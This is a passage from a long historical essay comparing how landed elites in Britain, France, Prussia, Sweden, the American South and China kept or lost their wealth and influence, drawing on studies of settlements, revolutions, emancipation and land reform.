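| 1919–1939 | Barely a tenth of the Commons comes from the landed interest | Large land sales, and men who succeed after about 1920 will die poorer |
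| 1940–1979 | The Lords' power of delay shrinks, and life peers arrive | Serious decline |
| 1980–2026 | Hereditary seats end | Recovery in real but not relative terms |

Measured by the personal fortunes in Bond and Morton's data, the landed class therefore lost its influence about a generation before its wealth. Farm rents, however, began to fall at about the same time as the class began to lose votes, so Cannadine can argue that the collapse in land values caused the loss of power. But the Duke of Westminster, who owned city land, remained enormously rich and still lost his veto at the same time as much poorer peers. Staying rich was not enough to keep a peer in power, although richer gentry might have been able to fight more elections.

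Loss of power may also have led to loss of wealth. A House of Lords with a veto would have had the power to block the 40% death duty of 1920, and peers who inherited after that year left much less than those who inherited before it. Peers with full powers might have softened the taxes of the 1920s, but they probably could not have prevented them. Governments in several countries raised taxes on the rich after the First World War, partly to compensate everyone else for their wartime sacrifices, and the Lords had let the duties of 1894 through when they still had a veto.

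### Land that its owner could not sell

Many landowners could not have sold their estates in 1875 even if they had known how much American wheat would lower their rents, because a legal arrangement called strict settlement tied up the land for their heirs. The apparent owner had only a life interest. He could live in the house and take the rents, but the estate would pass to his eldest son. When the son came of age, the two of them could break the settlement together. Usually they made a new one, in which the son received an immediate allowance and accepted a life interest, and the estate would pass to his own unborn son. If every generation did this, nobody ever held full legal title, because the right to the income was always separate from the right to sell.

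A settlement protected families from their own heirs. A foolish heir could gamble away a year's rents, or several years' rents if he found a willing lender, but he could not lose the land. He could pass on the estate without understanding farming, finance or what his agent did. A settlement demanded the least of owners of any safeguard they had, because a grandfather had already made the most important decision.

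But a settlement restricted clever heirs as much as foolish ones. Heirs who wanted money could mortgage the land more easily than sell it, and many did. By the middle of the eighteenth century, many families had debts built up over several generations, and in 1847 an observer claimed that half to two thirds of English land was mortgaged. Families spent most of the money on houses, marriages and entertaining, and relatively little on improving farms. The lenders were often merchants, manufacturers and shopkeepers, who gained a large claim on the income from land they would never own.

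Fixed charges made landowners' incomes very sensitive to a fall in rents. Take an invented estate with rents of £10,000 a year. The owner owes £1,000 to his widowed mother under the settlement, £1,500 in interest on the younger children's portions and £2,400 in mortgage interest, which leaves him £5,100. If rents then fall by 27%, as they did on average between 1878 and 1910, he receives £7,300 and still owes £4,900. His own income falls by more than half, to £2,400. He still holds the estate, and his neighbours may not notice the loss until he shuts up the house.

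Acts of Parliament from 1882 onwards let the holder of a life interest in an estate sell the land, but the money went to trustees, who kept it for the heirs. A sale could turn a farm into government bonds or railway shares without giving the seller a lump sum to spend or to risk in his own business.

### Why other families overtook the landowners

Settlements made it hard for landowners to sell their land and start a factory, but they don't explain why so few landowners invested their rents, which they were free to use as they liked. Doepke and Zilibotti point out that the middle classes, with far less money, bought most of the government's bonds in the eighteenth century and most of the shares in the East India Company. In one sample of people who founded large industrial firms in Britain between 1750 and 1850, 2.3% came from the peerage and gentry. That is more than their share of the population,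 about 1.4%, but far less than their share of the nation's capital.

Doepke and Zilibotti argue that landowners brought up their children to be landowners. In their model, parents care about their children's happiness and can shape two traits, patience and the taste for leisure. Teaching either takes effort, so parents teach whatever will be useful in the life they expect the child to lead.

Patience is valuable to someone whose income rises steeply. An artisan spent years as an apprentice and a travelling journeyman before he could open a shop, and in the model he earns twice as much in later life as in early life. The benefit of teaching a child patience depends on the logarithm of the ratio of later to earlier income. That logarithm is zero when income is level, so there is nothing to gain. Farm labourers and landowners both had fairly level incomes, so neither group taught their children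 patience.

The taste for leisure depends on how much of a family's income arrives without work. Let R be the rent a landowner gets if he spends all his time watching over the estate, and m the rent he gets if he never looks at it. The gap between them covers things like theft by administrators. If A measures his taste for leisure, the share of his time that he spends watching is

n = 1/A − m/(R − m),

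or zero if that is negative. Someone who lives entirely on wages would work for 1/A of his time. With A at 1.25, a wage earner works 80% of the time. A landowner whose estate yields 100 with full attention and only 20 without it works 55% of the time. If the estate yields 50 without any attention, he doesn't work at all. The size of the estate makes no difference.

The better the stewards are, the less the owner does, which is a different problem from theft by stewards. In the model, a parent who expects his son to have a great deal of free time teaches him to enjoy it, with riding, music and fox-hunting, and the son then finds work even less attractive than his father did. Over generations the family ends up with a strong taste for leisure and little patience. Each parent is sensibly preparing his child for a world in which the rents keep coming.

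When a new way to invest appears in Doepke and Zilibotti's simulation, the artisans put money into it at once, because they are patient and used to work, and the landowners never do. The artisans' families get rich, and since their children can now live off the business, they too start learning to enjoy leisure. Within a few generations they like it as much as the landowners do, and their fortunes grow more slowly. Doepke and Zilibotti cite a study of 1,149 British business leaders, which found that third-generation heirs did clearly worse than founders.

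British landowners lost their lead in wealth to merchants and industrialists, which fits the general pattern. In 1810 the average gentleman's estate in England was more than three times as large as the average merchant's or industrialist's, but by 1875 it was 16% smaller than theirs. Landowners made up 95% of the 189 people who died between 1809 and 1858 leaving over a million pounds, but 7% of the 273 who died as millionaires between 1900 and 1939. This is consistent with Bond and Morton's finding that peers stayed among the richest people in Britain, because they count any hereditary peer, including a tobacco manufacturer with a new barony. The peerage stayed rich partly by admitting people who had made fortunes in business.

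It is much harder to establish whether tastes caused the change, because nobody can measure how patient landowners were in 1780. Some historians argue that social rules kept landowners out of business, since a gentleman who went into trade could lose the respect of his friends. Veblen thought that the rich made a virtue of idleness because other people couldn't afford it. These explanations predict much the same behaviour as the model. Doepke and Zilibotti reply that gentlemanly habits spread to the middle classes in the nineteenth century, when copying them no longer brought any privileges, which suggests that people enjoyed them. But people may also have kept admiring a class that had been at the top for centuries. The model also leaves out borrowing, and its result weakens if people can borrow and lend freely.

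### Landowners who did put money into industry

Many landowners made money from industry by owning the land it used. Cornwall's mineral lords earned far more by leasing out mining rights than they could have from farming. According to Cornish Mining's *Mineral Lords*, they also helped finance the mines and set up the infrastructure, businesses and settlements around them. Other landowners owned blast furnaces or built textile mills on their land. Large urban landlords such as the Dukes of Westminster and Bedford collected rents from growing cities.

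Most of them, however, were landlords to industry, and usually leased out their furnaces and mills instead of employing managers to run them. Those who helped build mines and railways on their land generally insisted on regular payments on their investment and did not commit to funding the business's growth. Such owners gave up most of the gains from growth, and most of the reasons to learn the trade, in return for a safe income. The Irish landlords who let to middlemen had made a similar bargain, but industrial and urban rents rose so much during the nineteenth century that even a landlord on poor terms could do very well when the lease came up for renewal.

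Shares offered the same kind of income with even less trouble. The historian F. M. L. Thompson estimated that by the 1920s land was yielding about 3% a year, while securities paid 7% or 8%. An owner who sold £100,000 worth of farms and bought securities could raise his annual income from about £3,000 to £7,000 or £8,000. But he lost his tenants. Farmers who had once voted with him, rented from him and asked him for favours became independent owners, while he became a nearly anonymous shareholder in the companies he invested in. Many landowners preferred the higher income, particularly since the secret ballot and the county councils had already removed most of the advantage of having tenants. The loss of influence could therefore have been a cause of land sales rather than a result of them.

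### Did ignorance cause the decline?

Landowners as a class seem to have known rather little about what their land produced. They had withdrawn from the daily running of their estates since about 1700, and tenant farmers carried out nearly all of the later improvements in agriculture. But landowners grew steadily richer from 1790 to 1878, as their rents tripled. Their ruin came only after that, in the same years as a collapse in the price of wheat, so ignorance seems unlikely to have been the cause.

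More knowledge would also have done little for most landowners. An expert farmer with a thousand acres of wheat land in 1880 faced the same falling prices as a neighbour who had never walked his fields. He might have switched to dairy or market gardening sooner, which would have helped somewhat. But he could have escaped the fall entirely only by selling his land before it began, and the settlement on his estate probably prevented that.

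Lack of industrial skill doesn't explain much either. About 22% of the early industrialists were the sons of yeomen and other farmers, who knew no more about factories than landowners did. No more than 40% of the industrialists had fathers in the same industry or a closely related one. Younger sons are the best test, because they inherited no estate and had to find an occupation. Most Cambridge students came from landed families, and in samples of graduates from 1752 to 1849 about 60% went into the Church and none went into business or banking. Even between 1850 and 1899, only 7% went into business or banking. These men had education and family connections, so somebody would have taught them the trade if they had asked.

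The businessmen's peerages are further evidence against ignorance as the cause of lost fortunes. The families that received titles after 1884 started out much richer than the old landed families but lost more, until the difference disappeared. If understanding business protected a fortune, they should have done better. This isn't conclusive, because a manufacturer's grandson in 1950 may have understood the factory no better than a landed heir understood his estate.

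Ignorance did ruin some individuals. Dishonest promoters deceived a number of peers who ventured into the City of London, and these men, like Oblomov, signed things they couldn't judge. Aristocrats were also slow to learn that they could avoid death duties by handing over an estate during their lifetime or putting it into a private company. A competent solicitor could have told them, so here they lacked facts and advice more than ability. Their political losses had hardly anything to do with knowledge. Voters did not turn against landed candidates for being bad at farming, and the Parliament Act applied equally to peers who managed their own estates.

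### Income after power

Legal ownership of land was fairly durable. Beckett found that in 1980 half of the large landowners still had all or a substantial part of the core estate their family had owned a century earlier. Many of the rest had sold, and families that sold at a fair price kept their wealth in another form. Irish landlords were also paid for their land under the purchase acts. No British government confiscated the great estates, and courts kept enforcing leases for landlords who had lost all other authority over their tenants.

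Since the 1980s, those who kept their land have benefited from higher land prices, lower taxes on top incomes and a more favourable inheritance tax. In 1992 the government raised inheritance tax relief on farmland from 50% to 100%, and in 1995 it extended this to land let to tenants. Selling land for housing has been especially lucrative. In 2001, land with permission for housing was worth over £400,000 an acre on average, so an owner with 5,000 acres could make £20 million by selling 1% of them. The Blenheim Palace estate has sold 1,600 new homes. On many estates, farming's share of income has fallen from about 70% to about 30%, and the rest now comes from cottages, offices, weddings, shooting and film crews. These owners actively run their estates, but much of the increase in the value of their land came from planning rules and population growth, and would have happened without their work.

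The tax relief shows that landowners still have some influence, as any well-organised interest group can. They lobby lawmakers, whereas their great-grandfathers made the laws themselves. When the Labour government elected in 2024 proposed to cut the relief, many large landowners campaigned against it alongside smaller farmers. So Millidge was right about the political power of Britain's landowners, and the readers who disagreed with him were right about their wealth.

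Parliament still has many wealthy members. Macartney (2026), in *From aristocracy to ‘assetocracy’*, reports that more than 260 members of the House of Lords hold several shareholdings worth over £100,000 each, and that 14 are on the *Sunday Times* list of the richest people in Britain. He argues that a financial elite has replaced the landed one. His figures don't show whether the money affects what these members do in the chamber, which would require comparing their votes with their investments. These members got their seats by appointment. Rich people can still acquire political influence in Britain, often by giving money or time to a party, whereas a landowner in 1870 had it without doing anything.

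The present Duke of Wellington was one of the 26 hereditary peers who returned to the Lords in May 2026 with a life peerage. His heir can inherit the dukedom and whatever land comes with it, but not his seat in the Lords.

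## Nobles who governed and nobles who only collected: France and Prussia

British landowners lost their posts as county magistrates and their hold on Parliament within about forty years. French nobles had already lost most of their part in local government to royal officials before the Revolution of 1789, while Prussian nobles kept theirs into the twentieth century. Comparing France with Prussia therefore seems a good way to test whether owners keep their influence by doing something useful with it.

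### Tocqueville's argument

Alexis de Tocqueville, a politician from an old Norman noble family, made the best-known case that nobles who collect dues without governing eventually lose them. He begins his 1856 book *The State of Society in France Before the Revolution of 1789*, better known as *The Old Regime and the Revolution*, by asking why the French rose against feudal dues that were lighter than those in Germany. In most German states in 1788 a peasant could not leave his lord's land, and in some he owed three days of unpaid work a week. Serfdom had disappeared from nearly all of France so long before that nobody remembered when.

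Tocqueville's first premise is that many French peasants owned land. A law of 1790 had required each parish to list its landowners, and he found the lists for a few villages. Those villages already had between half and two thirds as many landowners as in his own day, although the French population had since grown by more than a quarter. Ownership mattered because a tenant could deduct any tithe from his rent, whereas an owner bore it himself.

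His second premise is that royal officials had taken over local government. Parish officers assessed taxes, repaired the church and called meetings. The Intendant, the king's administrator in each province, appointed some of these officers and the peasants elected the rest, so the lord chose none. Intendants regularly told their deputies that the lord was "only the principal inhabitant". Some great nobles still had courts, but the Crown had cut back the courts' powers so far that the nobles valued them mainly for the income.

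The third premise is that nobles nevertheless kept their dues. A peasant who bought a field paid the local lord a fee on the sale and yearly charges that he had no right to buy out. He usually had to grind his corn at the lord's mill and press his grapes in the lord's press, and he couldn't stop the lord's game from eating his crops. Nobles were also exempt from the taille, a royal tax that had risen tenfold in two centuries, with the increase falling almost entirely on peasants.

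Tocqueville concludes that people tolerated a lord's dues while he kept order, judged disputes and helped the poor, but came to hate the dues once he no longer did these things. The nobles had lost their authority but kept their legal right to an income, and the people who paid it saw no reason for it.

He adds that most nobles who could afford to leave the countryside did. The great nobility paid the capitation in Paris, and that tax was collected where people lived. Even the nobles too poor to leave showed what he calls "absenteeism of feeling". They no longer led the village, so they treated the peasants as debtors and demanded everything the law allowed, as a steward would have done. Tocqueville thinks nobles left because they had lost their political role. Earlier kings had encouraged them to come to court, but when the government tried to reverse the movement in the eighteenth century,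 it couldn't even slow it.

### Problems with the argument

Tocqueville gives two main causes for the hatred, that peasants owned land and that lords no longer governed locally, and France differed from most of Germany in both. He mentions one place that could help separate the two causes, the Rhineland, where peasants owned land and lived almost as freely as in France, and where revolutionary ideas spread fastest. This supports his point about ownership, but it supports his point about government only if lords there had also stopped governing, which he doesn't say.

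He also treats the quiet of the German countryside as a sign that peasants accepted their lords. But Prussian lords who controlled the local police could punish anyone who complained, so peasants may have hated them just as much and kept silent.

Tocqueville's best evidence from inside France is the Vendée, in the west, where peasants and nobles fought together against the Revolution. An Intendant had complained that the nobles there preferred living with their peasants to serving the king. Tocqueville argues that by staying they kept the peasants' loyalty, and he calls them the only country gentlemen in France who took up arms for the monarchy. He exaggerates, since the general de Puisaye, a nobleman from the Eure, led rebels in Normandy and helped organise the royalist landing at Quiberon. The Vendée also rose in 1793 against conscription and the treatment of its priests, which would have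 angered its peasants whoever their landlords were.

### What French nobles managed, and what they kept

Historians have since found many nobles who managed their land more carefully than Tocqueville suggests. In *The Noble as Landlord in the Region of Toulouse*, Forster describes the typical provincial noble as thrifty and attentive to his property, and argues that the idle, dull and poor country gentleman was a stereotype. Other nobles tried to supervise their stewards better. Tackett (2021) discusses the letters of Adrien Colson, the Longaunay family's private steward (*intendant*). The recently widowed marquise probably hired him to control her scattered estates more closely by having one man oversee them all, and many other noble families were apparently doing the same. For almost eighteen years Colson wrote to Lemaigre, his closest friend, who looked after her land in Berry. Their friendship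 probably made the estate easier to run, but it also meant that the marquise relied on one friend to check the other.

The Revolution took less land from the nobility than people often assume. In *La noblesse et les biens nationaux dans le département de l'Eure*, Bodinier (1991) traced every sale of confiscated property in the Norman department of Eure. Nobles held at least 125,000 hectares there before the Revolution, between a fifth and a quarter of the land. Between a third and a half of the noble families had a member who emigrated, and from 1792 the government confiscated the emigrants' property. It seized about 80,000 hectares in all but sold only 23,370, most of which had belonged to nobles.

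Families slowed the sales with every legal device they could find, including unpaid dowries, widows' rights and divorce. Where the state had a claim only to an emigrant's share of an inheritance, his relatives could buy the whole estate and pay the state only for his share. The sisters of one emigrant bought back a château and 319 hectares for 262,999 livres, of which the state received 59,364. Families bought back other land years later, when its buyers resold it. After these purchases, nobles had lost a little under 16,000 hectares.

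Nobles had meanwhile bought about 7,100 hectares that the state had taken from the Church and the Crown. Six of them bought another 630 hectares of other nobles' confiscated land. Bodinier also counts Napoleon as a noble, which adds the 646-hectare estate that Napoleon bought for Josephine after their divorce. That leaves a net loss of about 7,500 hectares, or 6% of what nobles had owned.

This small figure hides large losses, because the nobles who gained land were mostly not the ones who lost it. Ten buyers took more than half of the Church and Crown land that went to nobles, and the largest, a former chancellor of France, acquired 1,460 hectares. The most common outcome for the victims was to lose everything and recover nothing. A law of 1825 gave them government bonds paying 3%, but half the claimants in the Eure got no more than a few hundred francs a year.

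Other regions differed, but the general result seems to hold. In *Nobles in Nineteenth-Century France*, Higgs found that nobles remained greatly over-represented among the richest landowners and in politics. He also calculated that some landowners gained from the reforms, because the end of the tithe was worth more to them than the dues they had lost.

Nobles permanently lost their position as lords, but as in Britain, their landownership outlasted their power. The National Assembly declared the end of privileges on 4 August 1789, and the last feudal dues disappeared in July 1793. A noble who got his farms back in 1802 could collect rent from his tenants, but he no longer had a court or any claim on the peasants who owned their fields.

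How well a family managed its land had little to do with whether it lost it. The state confiscated estates because of what an owner or his heirs did in politics, so a careful farmer who emigrated was worse off than a negligent one who stayed at home. The Assembly abolished dues throughout France, so a conscientious lord lost his too. Tocqueville grants that some rich landowners looked after their peasants. If service protects a privileged class, apparently enough nobles have to serve to affect how people see the whole class, so each noble could leave it to the others.

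### The Junkers

The nobles of Prussia's eastern provinces, known as Junkers, farmed much of their land themselves, at first with their peasants' forced labour, and sold the grain. Prussia abolished serfdom in 1807. Many peasants then had to give their lord part of their land to own the rest outright, and the Junkers enlarged their farms and hired labourers. According to the historian Robert Berdahl, the Junkers survived a farming depression in the 1820s and went on to run very profitable commercial farms.

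Prussian nobles also governed. Until 1872 the owner of an estate controlled the police on it. The Landrat, who administered the district for the king, usually came from a local landowning family. When the government proposed to end the estate owners' police powers, the upper house of the Prussian parliament resisted until the king appointed 25 new members to pass the reform. Even after the reform, many of the new local officials were landowners, and a large estate remained a separate unit of local government, with its owner in charge, until the late 1920s. In elections to the Prussian lower house, men voted in public and in three classes according to the tax they paid, so a few rich men had as much weight as many poor ones.

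This influence became valuable when American and Russian grain drove prices down in the 1870s. The Junkers had supported free trade while they were exporting grain, but they now joined industrialists who wanted protection for iron. In 1879 the chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, a Junker himself, secured tariffs on both grain and iron. The duty on wheat and rye rose from one mark per 100 kilograms to five by 1887. British landowners, whose rents fell by more than a quarter, got no such help. Even an excellent farmer couldn't have kept up the price of rye alone, so here the Junkers' political power did more for their income than their farming skill did.

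It did not keep families on their land. After 1807 commoners could buy noble estates freely. Between 1835 and 1864 about 11,800 of these estates changed owners some 23,700 times, and about three fifths of the changes were ordinary sales. By the 1880s commoners owned most of the eastern estates, although nobles kept most of the largest. A merchant's son who bought an estate also took over its workers and much of its local authority. Large landowners in Prussia therefore kept their influence as a group after many of the families who first held it no longer owned their estates.

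In September 1945 the authorities in the Soviet occupation zone began confiscating every estate of more than 100 hectares without compensation. Further east, Poland and the Soviet Union took the estates, which most of the German owners had already fled. By then the owners had lost their special voting rights and local offices, but no evidence suggests that keeping these powers would have protected them from an occupying army. The confiscations applied equally to well-run and bankrupt estates.

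### How landowners influenced elections

All adult men could vote for the Reichstag, the parliament of the German Empire, and in theory their votes were secret. *Shaping Democratic Practice and the Causes of Electoral Fraud* (Ziblatt, 2009) uses the Reichstag's records of disputed results to study every general election from 1871 to 1912, more than 5,000 contests for seats. Ziblatt found that complaints of misconduct were significantly more common in districts where fewer people owned the land.

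He considered whether landowners pressured voters directly, for example by threatening to dismiss them, or controlled the officials who ran the elections, such as mayors, police and the Landrat. His evidence favoured control of the officials. An ordinary rich man could threaten his own workers, but a landowner whose cousin was the Landrat could also influence how the district counted votes and investigated complaints.

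Disputed elections are an imperfect measure of fraud. The records understate the link between large estates and fraud if people were too afraid of powerful landowners to complain, which may have happened in some districts. They would overstate it if opposition parties made a special effort to challenge results in districts with large estates. Ziblatt's finding also covers commoners with large estates as well as old noble families.

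*Does Landholding Inequality Block Democratization* (2008) examined a failed attempt in 1912 to reform Prussia's three-class voting system, and found that legislators from districts with more concentrated landownership were less likely to support the reform. The later *Labor Shortages, Rural Inequality, and Democratization* disputes this emphasis. Using Prussian districts between 1871 and 1912, it argues that election results depended on rural employment conditions, including shortages of farm workers, rather than on the distribution of land. This would make sense if workers who could easily find another job had less to fear from their landlord. It would also mean that a landowner's influence depended partly on the labour market, which he didn't control.

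Kersting and Bengtsson found that farmland was about as unequally distributed in Sweden as in Prussia, according to a summary on the political science site PoliSciData. Since the two countries had very different political histories, unequal landownership can't by itself explain the Junkers' power.

These studies also pose a problem for Tocqueville's view that people tolerated lords who governed because they got something in return. In Prussia, office gave landowners a way to interfere with the votes of people who might have preferred to be rid of them. Their continued influence through office therefore does not show that the public thought they were good stewards.

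### Sweden's slower decline

Swedish nobles lost their privileges gradually, without a revolution like the French one. Laws of 1789 and 1809 let commoners buy tax-exempt land previously reserved for nobles, and in 1809 nobles also lost their monopoly on the 120 highest public posts. The nobility had its own house in parliament until the reform of 1865–66. Even after that, nobles held far more than their share of high offices.

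Bengtsson, Missiaia and colleagues (2017), in *The Wealth of the Richest*, measured the wealth of Swedish nobles from probate inventories, which listed a person's debts and everything he owned, including land. They used 209 to 229 inventories of nobles for each of the years 1750, 1800, 1850 and 1900, and about 4,000 of commoners, and adjusted for the dead being older on average than the living.

| | 1750 | 1900 |
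|---|---|---|
| Average noble's wealth, compared with the average Swede's | 60 times | 19 times |
| Nobles' share of private wealth | 29% | 5% |
| Share of noble wealth held by the richest tenth of nobles | 70% | 82% |
| Nobles in the sample poorer than the average Swede | 22 of 209 | 91 of 227 |

The nobility's share of wealth fell to about a sixth of what it had been, but an average noble's lead over other Swedes fell only to about a third of what it had been. The rest of the drop in the nobility's share happened because the population grew much faster than the nobility did.

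The average also covers two groups that fared differently. Counts and barons increased land from 37% to 69% of their wealth, and land prices rose much faster than other prices. Untitled nobles moved into shares and loans, and many became no richer than their neighbours. But in 1900 nobles still left most of the largest fortunes in the sample.

A member of the Ramel family was among the three richest nobles in the sample in both 1750 and 1900. Malte Ramel, who died in 1750, had lived without any occupation. Otto Ramel, who died in 1900, had a degree in agriculture and had been a banker and a member of parliament. Otto may have been a much better manager, but he had also inherited an entailed estate, which no earlier heir could sell, during a century in which land prices soared. These two cases can't show how much competence contributed to the family's wealth.

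### Did stewardship protect influence?

The Prussian nobles knew how to farm and held public office, either of which might have protected them. Most French nobles had no part in local government, and Tocqueville thought that those who stayed on the land also managed it badly. We can't tell from these two countries alone whether the Prussians kept their influence through competence, through office or through something else, such as a king who needed them as army officers.

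The nobles of Toulouse and the English landowners are more informative. Some nobles around Toulouse managed their land carefully but had no local government to run, and they lost their feudal rights along with other French nobles. English landowners left farming to their tenants but ran the counties as magistrates, and they kept their influence until voters and elected councils replaced them. Both cases suggest that holding office protected public influence more than farming skill did. The evidence is weak because England had no revolution, and a revolution might have removed its landowners however well they governed.

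The comparison is better evidence that a legal right to income is not enough to secure it. French lords had held their dues for centuries, with working courts and valid contracts. Once they had no say in government, they depended on a state that could raise taxes and keep order without them, and in 1789 it stopped enforcing their claims. The Junkers kept their role in government for longer and could get the state to increase their income. Owners who leave both the work and the government to others would be in the French lords' position, and could do little if the state decided it no longer needed them.

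## Families that lost their property and regained their position

Most nobles in the Eure who lost land in the Revolution never got it back. Bodinier traced what happened to the land, but not what became of the owners' children. If a family's position depends on legal ownership of its land, those children should have ended up no better off than anyone else. Two groups of economists have tested this on other families, one in the American South after the Civil War and one in China after the land reform of around 1950.

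### Slaveholders after the Civil War

In 1860 about half the wealth of the American South consisted of enslaved people. Only 21% of white households there owned any, and fewer than 0.5% owned more than 50. Emancipation ended this ownership. Britain had paid its slaveholders £20 million when it abolished slavery, but American slaveholders outside the District of Columbia received no compensation. Between 1860 and 1870, median wealth among white Southerners fell by 38%, and wealth near the top of the distribution fell by 75%.

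Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021), in *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, compared white households that were equally rich in 1860 but held different shares of their wealth in enslaved people. Suppose two planters were each worth $20,000. One enslaved fifteen people, valued at about $800 each in the slave market, and owned $8,000 in land. The other enslaved one person and owned $19,200 in land. The first lost $12,000 at emancipation and the second lost $800, so any later gap between their families should reflect that loss rather than a difference in starting wealth.

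The 1860 census asked households what their property was worth, and a separate schedule listed slaveholders and how many people each held. Ager and colleagues matched names between the two lists county by county, rejecting a match if the household had declared too little property to own that many people. They identified about 175,000 of the 422,000 slaveholders this way. They then used names, ages and birthplaces to search for the same men in the 1870 census, their sons in 1900 and their grandsons in 1940.

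No census after 1870 asked about wealth, so the researchers estimated each son's wealth as the typical 1870 wealth for his occupation and place of residence. They gave each grandson an income score based largely on his occupation. The table compares each group with the families of men who had owned one slave and been just as rich in 1860.

| People held in 1860 | Father's wealth, 1870 | Son's estimated wealth, 1900 | Grandson's estimated income, 1940 |
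|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | −8% | +1% | +2% |
| 4–5 | −19% | 0% | +2% |
| 6–8 | −21% | −2% | +2% |
| 9–17 | −33% | −7% | +3% |
| 18 or more | −39% | −12% | −5% |

By 1900, the sons of men who had enslaved up to eight people had caught up, but the sons of larger slaveholders had not quite. None of the gaps among the grandsons is statistically distinguishable from zero, though the gap in the bottom row is imprecisely estimated and could be anywhere from 16% less to 7% more.

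Fortunes tend to even out between generations, so some recovery would have happened without any special advantage. Other studies find that when one father is 10% richer than another, his son ends up roughly 3% to 4% richer. At that rate, the sons in the bottom row would be expected to be 12% to 17% behind, and they were 12% behind. So the families that lost most recovered at about the normal speed, or slightly faster. Those that had held four to eight people recovered distinctly faster.

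Even this may overstate the sons' recovery, because the estimate treats a farmer with a thousand acres and a farmer with fifty as equally rich if they lived in the same county. Wrong matches could also distort the results. If the researchers mistook a stranger for a planter's son, he would probably look like an average Southerner, and the planter's family would seem to have recovered when it hadn't. In a 2019 version, Ager and colleagues estimated that the largest slaveholders had lost only 20% compared with owners of one slave, and that all the sons had completely recovered, but the published article says they recovered "almost entirely".

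All these comparisons are between Southerners, but the South as a whole fell far behind, including people who had never owned slaves. Among households that were richer than about nine tenths of Americans in 1860 and whose surnames suggest that they owned few or no slaves, the Southern ones had about 60% less wealth than the Northern ones in 1870. Their sons were still 37% behind in 1900, and their grandsons' incomes were 23% lower in 1940. Families suffered more lasting harm from living in a region that had become less productive at farming and had missed much of the industrial boom than from having their money in slaves.

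### What the slaveholders kept

The slaveholding families kept some of their property. Some politicians wanted to give Confederates' land to the former slaves, and President Andrew Johnson at first talked of confiscating the large estates. By 1866 that prospect had gone, and most planters kept their land, although land prices in the main cotton states had fallen by 60% by 1870. The study therefore shows what happens when a rich family loses a large part of its property, which is a weaker test of title than losing all of it.

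At least in Texas, they also kept much of their public influence after losing their most valuable property. *Long Shadow of Slavery* links the state's legislators between 1860 and 1900 to 1860 census records for themselves or their fathers' families. Men from slave-owning families held more than half the seats in almost every legislature until the late 1890s. By contrast, British peers still had their land in these decades but were about to lose their veto.

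Legislatures across the South helped planter families as landlords by passing laws that gave landowners first claim on a tenant's crop, made it an offence to lure away another man's workers, and let the police arrest black people who had no job. The laws did not restore slavery, and planters still had to pay workers more than they had spent on feeding and housing slaves, because freed workers could move to find better terms, and many did. But a family with land and friends in the legislature had a better chance of making money from free labour than a family without them.

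### Marriage, friends and skill

Ager and colleagues considered several explanations for the sons' success and found evidence against two of them. The first is that slaveholders were more able than other rich Southerners and their children inherited the ability. But the results hardly changed when they compared only families with the same surname, who would often be relatives. The second is that slaveholders were better at business. But their sons also caught up in towns, where the families they were compared with often owned shops and factories.

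Learning from their fathers how to manage farm workers probably does not explain the sons' recovery. The fathers had forced people to work in supervised gangs, but after the war a planter had to negotiate with tenants who could leave. The sons recovered just as well in counties that grew little cotton, where this kind of tenancy was less common. The families also did not divide what was left among fewer heirs, since they had about as many children as everyone else.

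The remaining explanation is connections. In Greene County, Georgia, Edward Copelan came from a plantation family that had lost its slaves and much of its money. He gave up farming, took a job as a clerk and became a very successful merchant. The historian who describes his career found that most of the "new men" who rose in the county after the Civil War came from its established families. Another historian found that more than 60% of mill owners in North Carolina's growing textile industry came from prominent planter or farming families. These families had intermarried and did business with one another.

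By contrast, an older study of 254 Southern industrialists concluded that about 80% had parents who owned no slaves. The two findings are hard to compare, because a prominent farming family may not have owned slaves and the other finding covers only North Carolina. But they suggest that the new industries were also open to people from outside the old elite.

Ager and colleagues tried to measure connections through marriage. The 1900 census doesn't list the maiden names of the sons' wives, so they estimated each wife's background from her first name, age and state of birth. If Georgia girls with a certain name in the 1850s tended to have rich fathers, a Georgia wife of the right age with that name probably did too. By this measure, slaveholders' sons married women whose fathers had been 5% to 10% richer in 1860 than the fathers-in-law of comparable men. The fathers-in-law also seem to have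 lost less in the war than the sons' own fathers did.

This evidence is quite indirect. It shows that the sons married well, but not that a father-in-law paid for a shop or found anyone a job, and marrying a rich woman could be a result of a man's recovery as well as a cause. Ager and colleagues say only that marriage and links to other elite families "may have aided" the recovery.

These connections also depend on someone still having money. A planter's son could marry into a family that had put more of its wealth into land or had been luckier. If every family in the circle had lost everything, a good marriage would have brought him little more than a respected name.

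### China's landlords and rich peasants

China came closer to that situation. From the late 1940s to the early 1950s, Communist officials sorted rural families into classes such as landlord, rich peasant, middle peasant and poor peasant. They took the landlords' land, animals and tools, and often part of what the rich peasants had, and gave them to poorer families. More than two fifths of the country's farmland changed hands. Estimates of how many landlords died in the violence range from several hundred thousand to millions. Within a few years, collective farms absorbed everyone else's land too, which ended private ownership of farmland.

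Families kept their class labels after they lost their land, and their children inherited the labels. During the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976, a landlord's child could expect public humiliation and poor chances of a good job or a place at university. Universities stopped choosing students by examination and did not resume until 1977. The Party began to remove the labels in 1979.

*Persistence through Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compares three generations using land reform archives, censuses and a modern household survey. The revolutions achieved their aim for a while, and the old elite's children, who grew up under Mao, had no great advantage over their neighbours. But the grandchildren of landlords and rich peasants now earn about 16% more than other people and have about 11% more years of schooling, which is one extra year for somebody with nine.

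The grandchildren inherited no land, so land can't explain this. Alesina and colleagues point to what parents could still teach at home. The grandchildren are more likely than others to think that hard work leads to success. They also value education more, are more individualistic, and are more comfortable with markets and with inequality. Parents probably passed down knowledge and skills in the same way, along with ties between relatives, which the revolutions had not broken.

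Values are the hardest part of this to test. People who have done well in China's markets have good reason to approve of markets and to credit their success to hard work, so their income may have produced these attitudes. The data also cover only families who survived and stayed. Many of the richest had fled to Taiwan or Hong Kong, and if the survivors were unusually shrewd or lucky, their grandchildren might have done well without any special upbringing.

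The official classes separated landlords, who lived mainly on rent, from rich peasants, who worked on their own farms and also hired labourers. If practical skill was what mattered, the rich peasants' grandchildren should have done better than the landlords', whose families had less reason to know much about farming. The main comparison groups the two classes together, so it doesn't show whether they did.

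Whatever the middle generation had learned from their parents, though, was of little use while the state assigned jobs and penalised their families. It became useful once universities chose students by examination again and people could go into business. Also, the gains are in income and schooling, which a family in China can have without any public influence.

### Who had a way back

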